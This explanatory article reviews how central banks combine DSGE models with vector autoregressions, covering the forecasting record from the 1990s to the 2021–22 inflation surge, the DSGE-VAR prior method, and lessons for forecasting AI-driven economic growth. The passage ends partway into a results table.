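# Combining economic theory with time-series models: the central-bank forecasting record and its lessons for forecasting AI-driven growth

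## What are structural and statistical forecasts, and why combine them?

Economists use two broad kinds of model to forecast growth, inflation and interest rates. A structural model uses equations to describe how households, firms and government behave and what constraints they face, so its forecasts follow from a stated mechanism. A statistical model forecasts from patterns in past data without explaining what causes them. Central banks have run both kinds side by side for decades, and economists have developed several ways to combine their forecasts.

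Forecasting growth under advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses the same problem on a larger scale. According to Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), US output per head has risen by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the spread of electricity and computers. Extending that trend to 2050 puts output per head about 63% above its 2024 level. A model of how AI replaces labour can give a very different result. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues worked out what would follow if AI performed almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth in that scenario reaches 15% a year, which would double output in five years, compared with 37 years at 1.9%. They attach no probability to the scenario, and under their mildest assumptions AI adds less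 than half a percentage point to growth in the same model.

The straight line is based on 150 years of data, all from economies in which people did nearly all the thinking. The growth model allows for machines taking over that work, but several of its key numbers are assumptions about a situation nobody has observed. Charles Jones, a co-author of the scenarios, gives weight to both in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He considers an acceleration "distinctly possible" after a century and a half of steady growth, but expects "weak links", the tasks that do not speed up, to slow it. Central banks regularly face milder versions of this disagreement, and they have a long record of how well each kind of forecast, and various combinations of them, performed.

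### Vector autoregressions

The standard statistical model in macroeconomics is the vector autoregression, or VAR. Christopher Sims proposed it in 1980, at a time when the turmoil of the 1970s had discredited the older forecasting models, some of which had hundreds of equations. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, review its first twenty years. In a VAR each variable depends on past values of itself and of all the others. With two variables, growth (y) and inflation (π), and one past quarter, the whole model is

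yₜ = c₁ + a₁₁yₜ₋₁ + a₁₂πₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ

πₜ = c₂ + a₂₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂₂πₜ₋₁ + e₂ₜ

Here t marks the quarter, the c's are constants, the a's are coefficients that the forecaster estimates by ordinary regression, and the e's are surprises. Suppose the regression gives c₁ = 1, a₁₁ = 0.5 and a₁₂ = −0.1. The forecaster can use these estimates without a theory of why a₁₂ is negative. If growth was 3% last quarter and inflation was 2%, the forecast for growth this quarter is 1 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.3%. To forecast next quarter, the forecaster puts this quarter's forecasts into the right-hand side, then repeats the step for later quarters.

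This small system has six parameters. The number grows quickly because each added variable brings a new equation and adds terms to all the existing ones. With seven variables and two lags (two past quarters), each equation has fourteen coefficients and a constant, so the model has 7 × 15 = 105 parameters. With nine variables and four lags, Stock and Watson count 333, and they conclude that macroeconomic data cannot reliably estimate so many without further restrictions. Their quarterly sample, 1960 to 2000, has 164 observations of each variable. Each equation in the nine-variable model has 37 coefficients, and with so few observations it will overfit, meaning that it fits chance movements in the sample that will not repeat, along with the regular patterns. Using only two or three variables reduces this problem, but Stock and Watson report that VARs of that size are often unstable and therefore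 forecast badly.

### DSGE models

Since the 2000s the main structural model at central banks has been the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, or DSGE model. It is dynamic because choices today depend on what people expect tomorrow, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy every period, and a general equilibrium model because all its markets clear together. Sbordone, Tambalotti and colleagues (2010), in *Policy Analysis Using DSGE Models*, describe three blocks that such models share. In the compact version that Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, use, each block comes down to one line:

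Spending: xₜ = E[xₜ₊₁] − (1/τ)(Rₜ − E[πₜ₊₁]) + shocks

Price setting: πₜ = βE[πₜ₊₁] + κxₜ + shock

Interest-rate rule: Rₜ = ρRₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(ψ₁πₜ + ψ₂xₜ) + shock

The letter x stands for the percentage gap between output and its trend, π for inflation and R for the central bank's interest rate (both measured from their long-run levels), and E for what people now expect. The spending line describes households, who buy less when interest rates are high relative to expected inflation and more when they expect a strong economy. The price-setting line describes firms, which raise prices in a boom because they must pay more for labour, and raise them further if they expect inflation to continue. The last line describes a central bank that gradually raises its rate when inflation or output is high.

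This model has thirteen parameters, including the sizes of its three shocks. A VAR with four lags of the same three variables has 39 coefficients, not counting the sizes of its shocks. The model needs fewer parameters because of theory. For instance, τ describes how reluctant households are to shift spending over time, and this one number shapes the path of all three variables after every shock, whereas a VAR has a separate coefficient for each link between current and past values.

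Structural models require many assumptions. In the model of Sbordone and colleagues, people know how their economy works and how likely each shock is. The model omits investment, trouble in financial markets, and the distinction between hours worked and people employed. Sbordone and colleagues concede that the 2008 crisis showed such assumptions "can fail miserably in some circumstances".

### Trend growth and fluctuations

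The gap x is defined relative to a trend. Trend growth is the growth rate that remains once business-cycle ups and downs are removed. If the trend is 2% and output grows by 3% this year, the extra percentage point is a fluctuation. The chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares US income per person since 1870 with a line rising 2% a year. The line fits well except during the Depression and the wartime recovery.

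For long forecasts, the trend matters far more than the cycle. A forecaster who underestimates growth by one percentage point in a single year underestimates the level of output by about 1%. But if trend growth is 3% and the forecaster assumes 2%, output will be 28% above the forecast after 25 years.

DSGE models like those above explain fluctuations around trend growth. In Del Negro and Schorfheide's version, technology grows at a constant average rate, with disturbances that fade. They describe this process as "exogenously given", meaning that the model does not explain it. A burst of innovation can permanently raise output, but growth always returns to the same average rate. Such models therefore have a mechanism for recessions and inflation but none for a change in trend growth, which is the point in dispute about AI.

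### Measuring how good a forecast is

Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a forecaster who misses growth by 0.2 percentage points one year and 1.4 the next has an RMSE of 1.0, although the average miss is 0.8.

Stock and Watson tested a vector autoregression (VAR) of inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. For each quarter from 1985 to 2000, they re-estimated the model on the data up to that point and forecast from there. For unemployment two years ahead, the VAR had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.78 percentage points, against 0.95 for an equation that used only past unemployment and 1.12 for the assumption of no change. For inflation at the same horizon, all three methods had an RMSE of 0.75 points. The extra variables improved the unemployment forecasts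 considerably but did not improve the inflation forecasts, which is a fairly typical result.

RMSE measures the accuracy of single-number forecasts. A density forecast instead gives a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, a bell curve for next year's growth centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point gives a probability of about two thirds that growth will be between 1% and 3%. Economists often grade density forecasts with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better. If growth turns out to be 2%, this bell curve scores −0.9, and a more confident one with the same centre and a standard deviation of half a point scores slightly better, at −0.2. If growth turns out to be 4%, the more confident forecast scores much worse, at −8.2 compared with −2.9. The log score is also what statisticians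 call a proper scoring rule. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under such a rule, a forecaster who knew the true distribution could not expect a better score by reporting a different one.

### Few parameters or many

Forecast errors that come from the model itself have two sources, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains however much data the forecaster has, because the model is wrong. Variance is the error from estimating parameters on a limited sample, and it grows with the number of parameters. A tightly specified structural model has low variance but large bias if its theory is mistaken, while a large VAR has little bias but high variance.

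A made-up example shows why averaging a structural and a statistical estimate can be more accurate than using either alone. Suppose a one-point rise in interest rates really lowers growth by 0.5 points. A theory puts the effect at 0.3, a constant error of 0.2. A regression on a short sample is right on average, but its estimate typically misses by 0.3. Averaging the two cuts the bias to 0.1 and the noise to 0.15. Since squared bias and squared noise add up, the RMSE of the average is √(0.1² + 0.15²), or about 0.18, compared with 0.2 for the theory and 0.3 for the regression. With four times as much data, the regression's noise would halve and it would beat the theory on its own, so theory helps most when data are scarce.

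Combining theory with the regression does not help if the theory is badly wrong. If the theory had implied that higher interest rates *raise* growth by 0.5 points, the average of theory and regression would have an RMSE of 0.52, far worse than the regression alone. The weight given to the theory matters as much as the decision to use it.

The two kinds of model are also less distinct in practice than in this example. Sims (2006), in *Making Macro Models Behave Reasonably*, observes that modellers tend to make behavioural models fit the data better by adding delays and frictions that have little basis in economic theory. A DSGE model with many such additions is therefore less structural.

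### The Lucas critique

Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a change of policy will often alter the relations found in past data. People decide how much to spend, invest or produce partly based on their expectations, which depend on the policy in force. The coefficients in a regression on data from one policy regime therefore reflect the expectations people held at the time, as well as their aims and constraints. When the policy changes, those expectations change, and the old coefficients no longer apply.

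One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for business investment. The best forecasting work of the day treated any such credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to invest now. He calculated that if credits are frequent but always short-lived, introducing one has about seven times as much effect on how much capital firms want as the permanent-credit method implies. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the multiple is about 4.5.

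Lucas did not dispute that fitted models forecast well over short horizons, and he expected them to improve, but he denied that this success was evidence about what would happen under a new policy. Stock and Watson, writing 25 years later about policy analysis with VARs, called the practical importance of this problem a matter of debate.

Lucas's argument is a reason to use theory whenever the past is a poor guide, and it seems natural to extend it to technology. If machines learn to do work that only people could do, firms will choose differently between hiring workers and buying equipment, and the old relations among wages, investment and output will shift. Lucas himself, however, treated technological shifts in production separately. He offered no theory of them and wrote in a footnote that they are probably well described by a random walk, a series that moves in unpredictable steps.

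A structural model also helps only with changes it has a mechanism for. If the central bank adopts a new interest-rate rule, an economist can put new values of ψ₁ and ψ₂ into the three equations above, solve them again, and see how households and firms would respond. But trend growth is a constant in this model, so if AI changes it, the economist has to reset it by hand. For AI, the critique is therefore an argument for using a different theory that explains what causes growth.

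### Three ways to combine

Forecasters can bring theory and data together inside the parameters of one model, across the finished forecasts of several models, or by judgement.

Forecasters who combine theory and data when estimating a model's parameters usually use Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about a parameter before they see the data, and update it with the data to get a posterior. Suppose the prior puts trend growth at 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a few years of new data give an estimate of 4% with a standard error of 1 point. Bayes' theorem weights each by its precision (one over the squared uncertainty), so the prior counts four times as much as the data and the posterior centres on 2.4%. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 points, the posterior would centre on 3.6%. The same data can therefore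 lead to very different forecasts, depending on how confident the forecaster was in the 2% prior.

A prior can come from an economic model. Del Negro and Schorfheide's DSGE-VAR pulls the coefficients of a VAR towards the values that a DSGE model implies, as if the forecaster had added artificial data from the theory to the real data. In *Take your model bowling* (2003), they draw on the Lucas critique to argue that such a prior should be particularly useful for forecasting the effects of a policy change, about which past data are least informative.

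Combining finished forecasts leaves each model unchanged. If a DSGE model gives 2% growth and a VAR gives 3%, equal weights give 2.5%. With density forecasts, the forecaster averages whole distributions, and economists call the result a pool. A pool can keep two rival views visible. If one model's distribution is centred on 2% and the other's on 15%, an equal-weight pool has two humps, whereas averaging the point forecasts would give 8.5%, which neither model supports.

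Judgement means changing model output by hand, and it is older than the formal methods. Lucas described the routine of the early 1970s, in which a forecaster who saw an equation overpredict by, say, half a point for several quarters would lower its constant by half a point. He credited this practice with making the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, a large US model of the period, better than those from its published equations. Forecasters call these corrections add factors, and they bring in information that the equations lack. Sims accepts that modellers will always want to push results in a more reasonable direction, but he warns that repeated unsystematic repairs can create new faults faster than they fix old ones. He favours Bayesian methods, which could make the influence of modellers' beliefs more explicit and systematic.

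## Which has forecast better, theory or time series?

Neither kind of model has clearly forecast better overall. The ranking changes with the variable, the horizon and the period, and in calm years the differences have usually been small. Most of the evidence concerns one DSGE model, whose US version Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. It extends the three equations for spending, prices and interest rates by having wages as well as prices adjust slowly, households form habits, and investment add to the capital stock. Economists estimate it on seven quarterly series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate. Smets and Wouters found that it forecast better than VARs, and Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, credit that finding with making central banks take such models seriously.

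### Professional forecasters as the yardstick

*DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2012) re-estimated the Smets-Wouters model four times a year from 1992 to 2011 and compared its forecasts with two sets of professional forecasts. One is the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of about fifty banks, companies and consulting firms. The other is the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare before each interest-rate meeting. The Fed releases it only after five years, so the Greenbook comparison ends in 2004. Professionals can use any model and adjust the results by hand, which makes their forecasts a demanding benchmark.

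Statistical agencies revise GDP figures for years, so Del Negro and Schorfheide gave the model only the figures available at each date. Official figures also arrive late, so in late March 1992 the latest GDP figure was for the end of 1991, and forecasters still had to estimate, or "nowcast", growth in the quarter just ending. The model used data only through December, while the professionals had already seen several weeks of news about jobs, prices and interest rates.

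This head start made a large difference at first. For quarterly growth in the current quarter, the Blue Chip consensus had an RMSE of 0.42 percentage points, and a version of the Smets-Wouters model had 0.58, or about 2.3 points at an annual rate. But the model's error rose only to 0.67 at the eighth quarter. The Blue Chip consensus was more accurate on both growth and inflation over the first few quarters, and the model was more accurate from the fifth quarter to the eighth. The model was also slightly more accurate than the Greenbook at every horizon except the current quarter.

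Del Negro and Schorfheide then gave the model the professionals' nowcasts. Its error for growth in the current quarter fell from 0.58 to 0.43, but its growth forecasts for later quarters did not improve. Growth in one quarter is a poor guide to growth in the next, so better information about the current quarter does little to improve later forecasts. Interest rates move slowly, so the benefit lasted longer for them, and the error four quarters ahead fell from 0.35 to 0.31. The professionals' lead on growth came mostly from fresher information about the current quarter.

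The choice of target matters too. A finance ministry may care more about average growth over the next two years than about growth in the eighth quarter alone. The average includes the early quarters, where the professionals did best, so scoring forecasts on it favours them.

### Simple and large time-series models

Isolating the contribution of theory requires a comparison with a purely statistical model, because professional forecasters use theory too. Del Negro and Schorfheide collected twelve sets of DSGE results from nine papers and compared each with an AR(2), a three-coefficient autoregression that forecasts a variable from its own last two values.

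One quarter ahead, the DSGE models were about level with the AR(2) on output growth and generally worse on inflation and interest rates. They did better a year ahead, when more than half of them beat the AR(2) on growth and about half beat it on inflation and interest rates, though one had an RMSE for growth almost twice the AR(2)'s. Del Negro and Schorfheide conclude that carefully specified DSGE models can compete with simple benchmarks, especially over the medium run, but that a statistical model built to forecast one particular series can still beat them.

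Gürkaynak, Kisacikoglu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, compared the two approaches directly. For each quarter from 1992, they estimated the Smets-Wouters model and several statistical models on the previous twenty years of data, then forecast up to eight quarters ahead. This rolling window drops an old quarter whenever it adds a new one, so the estimates can adapt when the economy changes. Their forecasts end in the third quarter of 2007, just before the financial crisis, which they thought a model without a financial sector could not be expected to foresee.

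The statistical models were an autoregression, a VAR of three series (growth, inflation and the interest rate), a Bayesian VAR of all seven series in the Smets-Wouters model, and a forecast of no change. The table shows their RMSEs in percentage points per quarter, calculated from the ratios that Gürkaynak and colleagues report.

| Model | Growth, 1 quarter ahead | Growth, 4 quarters | Growth, 8 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | Inflation, 4 quarters | Inflation, 8 quarters |
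|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smets-Wouters DSGE | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Autoregression | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Three-variable VAR | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Seven-variable Bayesian VAR | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| No change | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The autoregression forecast growth slightly better in the first quarter, and the DSGE model forecast it better at most later horizons. For inflation, the DSGE model was better in the first quarter and the autoregression was better afterwards. The differences in accuracy for growth were small enough to be due to chance, but most of those for inflation from the third quarter onwards were statistically significant.

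The seven-variable Bayesian VAR did badly, with an inflation error in the first quarter more than two and a half times that of the DSGE model. Smets and Wouters had used a Bayesian VAR as their benchmark, and later researchers followed them. Gürkaynak and colleagues think the seven-variable model has too many parameters, even with a prior to restrain them. They also suspect the prior is a problem because it pulls every series towards a random walk, which describes output growth poorly. Del Negro and Schorfheide similarly note that the benchmark VARs in this literature usually leave out refinements to the prior that are known to improve forecasts. A good part of the DSGE model's early reputation therefore came from outperforming a weak benchmark.

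The inflation result depends on how much past data the models use. Gürkaynak and colleagues repeated the exercise using all past data at each date instead of the last twenty years. The DSGE model then beat the autoregression on inflation at every horizon, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Eight quarters ahead, the DSGE model's RMSE was 0.26, against 0.40 for the autoregression. The autoregression probably did worse because the longer sample includes the high inflation of the 1970s, which raises its forecasts. When each model uses the sample that suits it better, their RMSEs are nearly equal, at 0.23 for the DSGE model and 0.22 for the autoregression four quarters ahead, and 0.26 and 0.27 eight quarters ahead. However, a forecaster in 1992 could not have known which sample would suit which model.

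### Hindsight in the design of a model

The same difficulty affects the DSGE model more deeply. Using real-time data keeps later figures out of the estimation, but it does not remove the designers' knowledge of what happened later. Smets and Wouters chose their equations and priors in the 2000s, when they had seen data up to about 2004. When a researcher estimates the model on data up to 1994 and uses it to forecast 1995, the parameters come from the earlier data, but Smets and Wouters chose the equations already knowing what happened in 1995.

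For example, Smets and Wouters centred their prior for long-run inflation on about 2.5% a year, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. This was sensible in 2007, after more than a decade of low inflation, but it would have been a bold guess in 1992, when inflation had been much higher for most of the previous twenty years. When Del Negro and Schorfheide tried a looser prior, centred on 3% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the model's estimate of long-run inflation rose from just under 3% to between 4% and 5%. Its medium-run forecasts got worse, above all for inflation. Some of the model's accuracy therefore depended on a prior that few people would have chosen with such confidence in 1992.

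Del Negro and Schorfheide also tried an alternative to the tight prior, letting the model's inflation target drift over time. They estimated the target using surveys of professional forecasters' expectations for inflation over the next ten years. These surveys began long before the model existed, and the estimates used only answers already public at each date. Even with the looser prior, this version forecast slightly better than the original. It can also adapt if long-run inflation changes again, which a tight prior around 2.5% makes difficult.

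The same approach failed for growth. Del Negro and Schorfheide also let productivity growth drift and tied it to ten-year growth expectations from surveys. The error in the growth forecast rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for the current quarter and from 0.67 to 0.86 at eight quarters. At eight quarters, the forecasts were too high by an average of half a percentage point a quarter, compared with a tenth of a point before. The surveys appear to have been too optimistic. This result bears directly on forecasting AI-driven growth because it is one of the few tests here in which a central-bank model took its view of trend growth from outside experts, and its forecasts got worse. It is only one test, though, and Del Negro and Schorfheide point out that their sample is too short to judge ten-year forecasts because the years from 1992 to 2011 contain only two separate decades.

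According to Gürkaynak and colleagues, a true test can start only once a model is finished, which leaves about three years of their sample, from 2005 to 2007. Towards the end of the sample, the DSGE model's inflation forecasts and its short- and medium-horizon interest-rate forecasts got worse compared with those of the simpler models. The researchers call the deterioration "striking" and offer hindsight as a possible explanation. Three years is a short test, however, and for output growth the DSGE model gained on the autoregression over the same period. Even without those three years, there is reason to distrust the earlier results, because the designers had already seen the data that their model was later used to forecast.

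### When there is little to forecast

Almost all these tests cover the Great Moderation, the period of unusually stable growth and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. Edge and Gürkaynak tested how much the Smets-Wouters DSGE model could add to the Greenbook and a Bayesian VAR. They confirmed, using forecasts from 1992 to 2004, that the DSGE model had the lowest RMSE of the three for growth at all horizons and for inflation at all but the shortest. They then examined how good the best forecast was.

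To find out, they ran a regression of actual outcomes on the forecasts. A good forecast has a slope close to 1, meaning that when the forecast is a point higher, the outcome is also a point higher on average. It also has a high R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecast accounts for. Four quarters ahead, the DSGE model's inflation forecasts had a slope of 0.21 and an R² of 0.02, and its growth forecasts had a slope of 0.51 and an R² of 0.08. The other two did no better. The Greenbook's growth forecasts at that horizon had a slightly negative slope and an R² of zero.

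A constant forecast did about as well as all three, and often better. Edge and Gürkaynak set the constant equal to the actual average for the period, which gave it some hindsight, but it contained no information about when growth or inflation would be high or low. Six quarters ahead, the DSGE model's typical inflation error was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate. To be 95% sure of covering the outcome, a central bank would have needed a range 3.6 points wide, such as 0.2% to 3.8%.

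A hypothetical example shows why rankings mean little in such conditions. Suppose quarterly growth is 0.8% plus pure chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best possible forecast is 0.8% every quarter, which gives an RMSE of 0.5. A model that adds random noise to that forecast, typically 0.15 points, has an RMSE of 0.52, so it would look competitive with the best possible forecast.

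Monetary policy can also make inflation unpredictable. If a central bank expects inflation to rise, it raises interest rates to prevent this. If it succeeds, the predictable part of inflation disappears and only surprises remain. Simple DSGE models imply this when policy responds strongly to inflation, so poor forecasts can even be a sign that the theory is right. But Edge and Gürkaynak caution that a model in which inflation is just a constant plus noise, with no central bank, has the same implication, so when inflation is unpredictable, forecast performance can't be used to tell a correct model from a wrong one.

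Earlier work by Christina and David Romer supports this reading. They found that the Greenbook predicted inflation very well up to eight quarters ahead. Their sample included years when inflation swung widely, so there was much more to predict.

From this evidence, Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasting ability is the wrong way to judge a DSGE model, whose main purpose is to work out what would happen under different policies. Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues (2024) disagree in *The New York Fed DSGE Model*, arguing that it is hard to see why anyone should trust a model's policy estimates if it forecasts poorly. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Edge and Gürkaynak's argument relies on evidence from a calm period. When growth and inflation move a great deal, failing to predict those movements does count against a model.

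### From the financial crisis to the inflation surge

The first such test came in 2008. Edge and Gürkaynak extended their comparison to early 2010, using Blue Chip forecasts because the Greenbook was not yet public. A year ahead, the DSGE model, the Bayesian VAR and the professionals all missed the recession and then its depth. The professionals improved as each quarter came closer because they could follow monthly data and policy news, which the two models could not. Both models also implied deeply negative interest rates, since neither contained a lower limit on them. Economists responded by adding financial frictions to DSGE models. These help in financial turmoil but, according to evidence cited by Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and Hauzenberger (2022), tend to make forecasts worse in quiet times.

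The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs a model of this extended type, and it has the best kind of record because its economists made the forecasts in real time. They have produced them eight times a year since 2011 for the Fed's policy meetings and have published them since 2014. Del Negro and colleagues compared these forecasts, for quarters up to mid-2023, with the Blue Chip consensus and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because its forecasts are always older than the professionals', often by a whole quarter of data, and because a single model is being compared with averages of many forecasters.

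From 2011 to 2019 the model was about as accurate as the professionals on output growth and slightly less accurate on inflation. Del Negro and colleagues leave out the second and third quarters of 2020, when growth swung so sharply that a forecast made in April had a large advantage over one made in January. After that, errors at all but very short horizons were at least twice as large as before the pandemic, both for the model and for the professionals. The model fell behind the professionals on growth at long horizons, partly because of forecasts made during the worst months of the pandemic, and its inflation forecasts fell much further behind than before.

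In December 2021 the model attributed almost all of the rise in inflation to cost-push shocks, which raise prices without any increase in demand. The effects of such shocks had faded in past data, so the model forecast that inflation would soon fall. Professional forecasters expected much the same, and both were far off. The model's forecast for growth in 2022 was lower than the professionals' and more accurate. Six months later it forecast a drop in economic activity that never came. Del Negro and colleagues suggest that the pandemic's cost-push shocks may have lasted longer than earlier ones. The model may also have missed the effect of government payments that shifted money between households, because it treats all households as one.

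A structural model can therefore share the weakness of statistical models. The equations came from theory, but the economists had estimated from past data how long each kind of shock lasts. They also changed the model as events unfolded, so its forecasting record partly reflects those revisions. In spring 2020 they added special pandemic shocks, and later that year they replaced its interest-rate rule when the Fed changed its strategy.

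The errors were larger in Europe. Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, report that staff projections from December 2021 were wrong by 8 percentage points on inflation by the end of 2022, and by almost one percentage point on GDP. ECB-BASE is a semi-structural model of the euro area, in which theory supplies some equations and the data determine others more freely. According to the ECB (2025), it would also have made significant errors if given the same assumptions as the staff. Angelini and colleagues use the model to attribute about 70% of the inflation error to unexpected energy and food prices, most of which followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Neither a VAR nor a better model of how prices respond to energy costs would have predicted the war.

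On the most recent evidence, a well-maintained DSGE model forecasts output growth about as well as professional forecasters do, but is clearly worse at forecasting inflation. How it compares with time-series models is harder to judge. Del Negro and colleagues did not test one, and the comparison by Gürkaynak and colleagues, which ended in 2007, found similar accuracy for the DSGE model and a simple autoregression. Neither result is a good reason to discard one kind of model in favour of the other.

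## How does a theoretical model become a prior for a statistical one?

The DSGE-VAR method, which Del Negro and Schorfheide published in 2004, turns a theory into a prior by adding artificial observations to the real data. The artificial observations behave as growth, inflation and interest rates would if the theory were true. A single number, the prior weight λ, sets how strongly the theory influences the estimates, and the forecaster can use the real data to choose it.

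### From random walks to economic theory

Forecasters put priors on VARs long before they used DSGE models. The best-known is the Minnesota prior, which Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Christopher Sims described in 1984. It pulls a VAR towards independent random walks, in which the best forecast of each variable is its latest value. In the equation for the interest rate, for example, it pulls the coefficient on last quarter's interest rate towards one and the coefficients on all other past values towards zero. The choice was practical, because forecasters knew that no-change forecasts were fairly accurate. The prior has no basis in economics and does not account for how variables move together, such as central banks' tendency to raise interest rates when inflation rises.

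*Supplanting the Minnesota prior*, a 1994 article by Beth Ingram and Charles Whiteman, derived a prior from a simple growth model in which households decide how much to work, consume and invest, and changes in technology cause booms and recessions. According to Del Negro and Schorfheide, this prior helped forecast output, consumption, investment and hours worked. The prior could not help with inflation or interest rates, because the model contained no money and no central bank.

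Ingram and Whiteman had also worked with David DeJong on a version that built the prior from simulated data. In a Bank of England working paper, *DSGE-based priors for BVARs and quasi-Bayesian DSGE estimation*, Filippeli, Harrison and Theodoridis (2018) note that forecasters using that version had no way to reduce the theory's influence when the data contradicted it. Del Negro and Schorfheide solved this problem by adding λ. They also used a theory that covers inflation and interest rates, the three-equation model described in the first section.

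### Building the prior

Del Negro and Schorfheide start by collecting the theory's thirteen parameters in a list called θ (theta) and giving each its own prior. For example, they centred the prior for trend growth on 0.5% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points.

For a given θ, the forecaster solves the model and calculates the moments it implies. These are the averages and variances of the three series, and the covariances that show how closely each series moves with past values of itself and the others. A regression needs only these moments from a dataset. The forecaster could simulate data and run a regression on them, but each simulation would give a slightly different prior. Del Negro and Schorfheide instead use the exact moments, as if they came from λT artificial observations, where T is the number of real ones. With 80 real quarters and λ = 0.5, the theory counts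 as 40 quarters of data.

The estimate of the VAR's coefficients, for a given θ, is then

Φ̃ = (λTΓ\*xx + X′X)⁻¹ (λTΓ\*xy + X′Y)

Y contains the current values of the variables, and X contains a constant and their past values. X′X measures how much the past values vary in the real data, and X′Y measures how they move with the current values. Γ\*xx and Γ\*xy are the per-observation values of these quantities implied by the theory. The formula is an ordinary regression on the real and theory-implied data together, and its estimate, Φ̃, is the mean of the posterior distribution.

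If λ = 0, the artificial terms disappear and the formula gives the ordinary regression estimate. As λ approaches infinity, the artificial terms outweigh the real ones, and the VAR's coefficients approach the values that the theory implies. The data still help to determine θ, so setting λ = ∞ is roughly the same as estimating the DSGE model itself. The match is inexact because a VAR with a limited number of lags can only approximate a DSGE model.

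The forecaster does not know θ, so a computer repeats the calculation for thousands of possible values, favouring those that bring the theory's moments close to the data's. In 2003 an ordinary PC could produce 25,000 draws in under ten minutes. The procedure also estimates the theory's parameters. With λ = 1 and US data from 1959 to 1979, the 90% range for trend growth narrowed from 0.1–0.9% a quarter to 0.5–1.0%. The data can change the estimate of trend growth, but trend growth is still constant in the theory, and so in all the artificial observations.

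### An example with one coefficient

Suppose growth depends only on its own value in the previous quarter, with both measured from their average. A regression on the real data gives a coefficient of 0.6, while the theory implies 0.2. If growth varies equally in the real and the artificial data, the formula reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = (0.6 + λ × 0.2) / (1 + λ)

The theory's weight in this average is λ/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 0.6 to 5 raises that weight from 0.375 to 0.83 and lowers the estimate from 0.45 to about 0.27. If growth is now two points above average, the regression alone predicts that it will be 1.2 points above average next quarter. Adding the theory lowers that forecast to 0.9 points with λ = 0.6 and to about 0.5 with λ = 5.

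The assumption of equal variation matters because observations that vary more have more influence on a regression estimate. If the theory implied twice the variance of the real data, each artificial observation would count double. At λ = 0.6, the theory's weight would then be 0.55 instead of 0.375, and the estimate would be 0.38.

### Choosing the prior weight

Del Negro and Schorfheide try a range of values for λ and keep the value, λ̂, with the highest marginal data density. This is the probability density that the model, including its prior, assigns to the observed data. An ordinary regression always fits its own sample best, so choosing λ by fit alone would always give λ = 0. The marginal data density penalizes a loose prior because it spreads its probability over many combinations of coefficients, most of which fit badly. A higher λ concentrates the probability near the theory's values,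 which raises the density if those values are roughly right.

Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2006), in *On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models*, work out λ̂ for a model with one coefficient. When the real and artificial data vary equally, their formula implies a simple rule for the theory's weight:

λ̂ / (1 + λ̂) = (s/d)²

Here s is the standard error of the regression estimate and d is the distance between that estimate and the theory's value. In the example above, d is 0.4. If s is about 0.245, the theory's weight is 0.375 and λ̂ is 0.6. If a longer sample cuts s to 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.06. If s is 0.4 or more, λ̂ is infinite, because the data are too imprecise to contradict the theory. A high λ̂ can therefore mean that the theory is good or merely that the sample is short.

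An earlier version of the same study, *On the Fit and Forecasting Performance of New-Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues, 2004), explains that the logarithm of the marginal data density is, loosely speaking, a score for forecasts one period ahead. A central bank that uses it to choose λ would be choosing by how well the model predicts the next quarter, even if the bank wants to forecast growth over four years.

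### Forecasts from 1975 to 1997

Del Negro and Schorfheide tested the method on US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the Fed's main interest rate. They made forecasts at 90 dates from 1975 to 1997, each time estimating a VAR with four lags on the previous 80 quarters. Each equation had 13 coefficients, which left about six observations per coefficient, a ratio similar to that in the larger VARs central banks used at the time. They chose λ at each date using only the data in that sample. It was usually around 0.6, equivalent to 48 quarters of artificial data.

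They compared the DSGE-VAR with an unrestricted VAR, which has no prior, and with a VAR that used the Minnesota prior. The table shows the percentage by which the DSGE-VAR reduced the RMSE. A negative number means its forecasts were less accurate. The growth and inflation forecasts are for the total change up to the given quarter.

| Quarters ahead | Growth, vs unrestricted | Growth, vs Minnesota | Inflation, vs unrestricted | Inflation, vs Minnesota | Interest rate, vs unrestricted | Interest rate, vs Minnesota |
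|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
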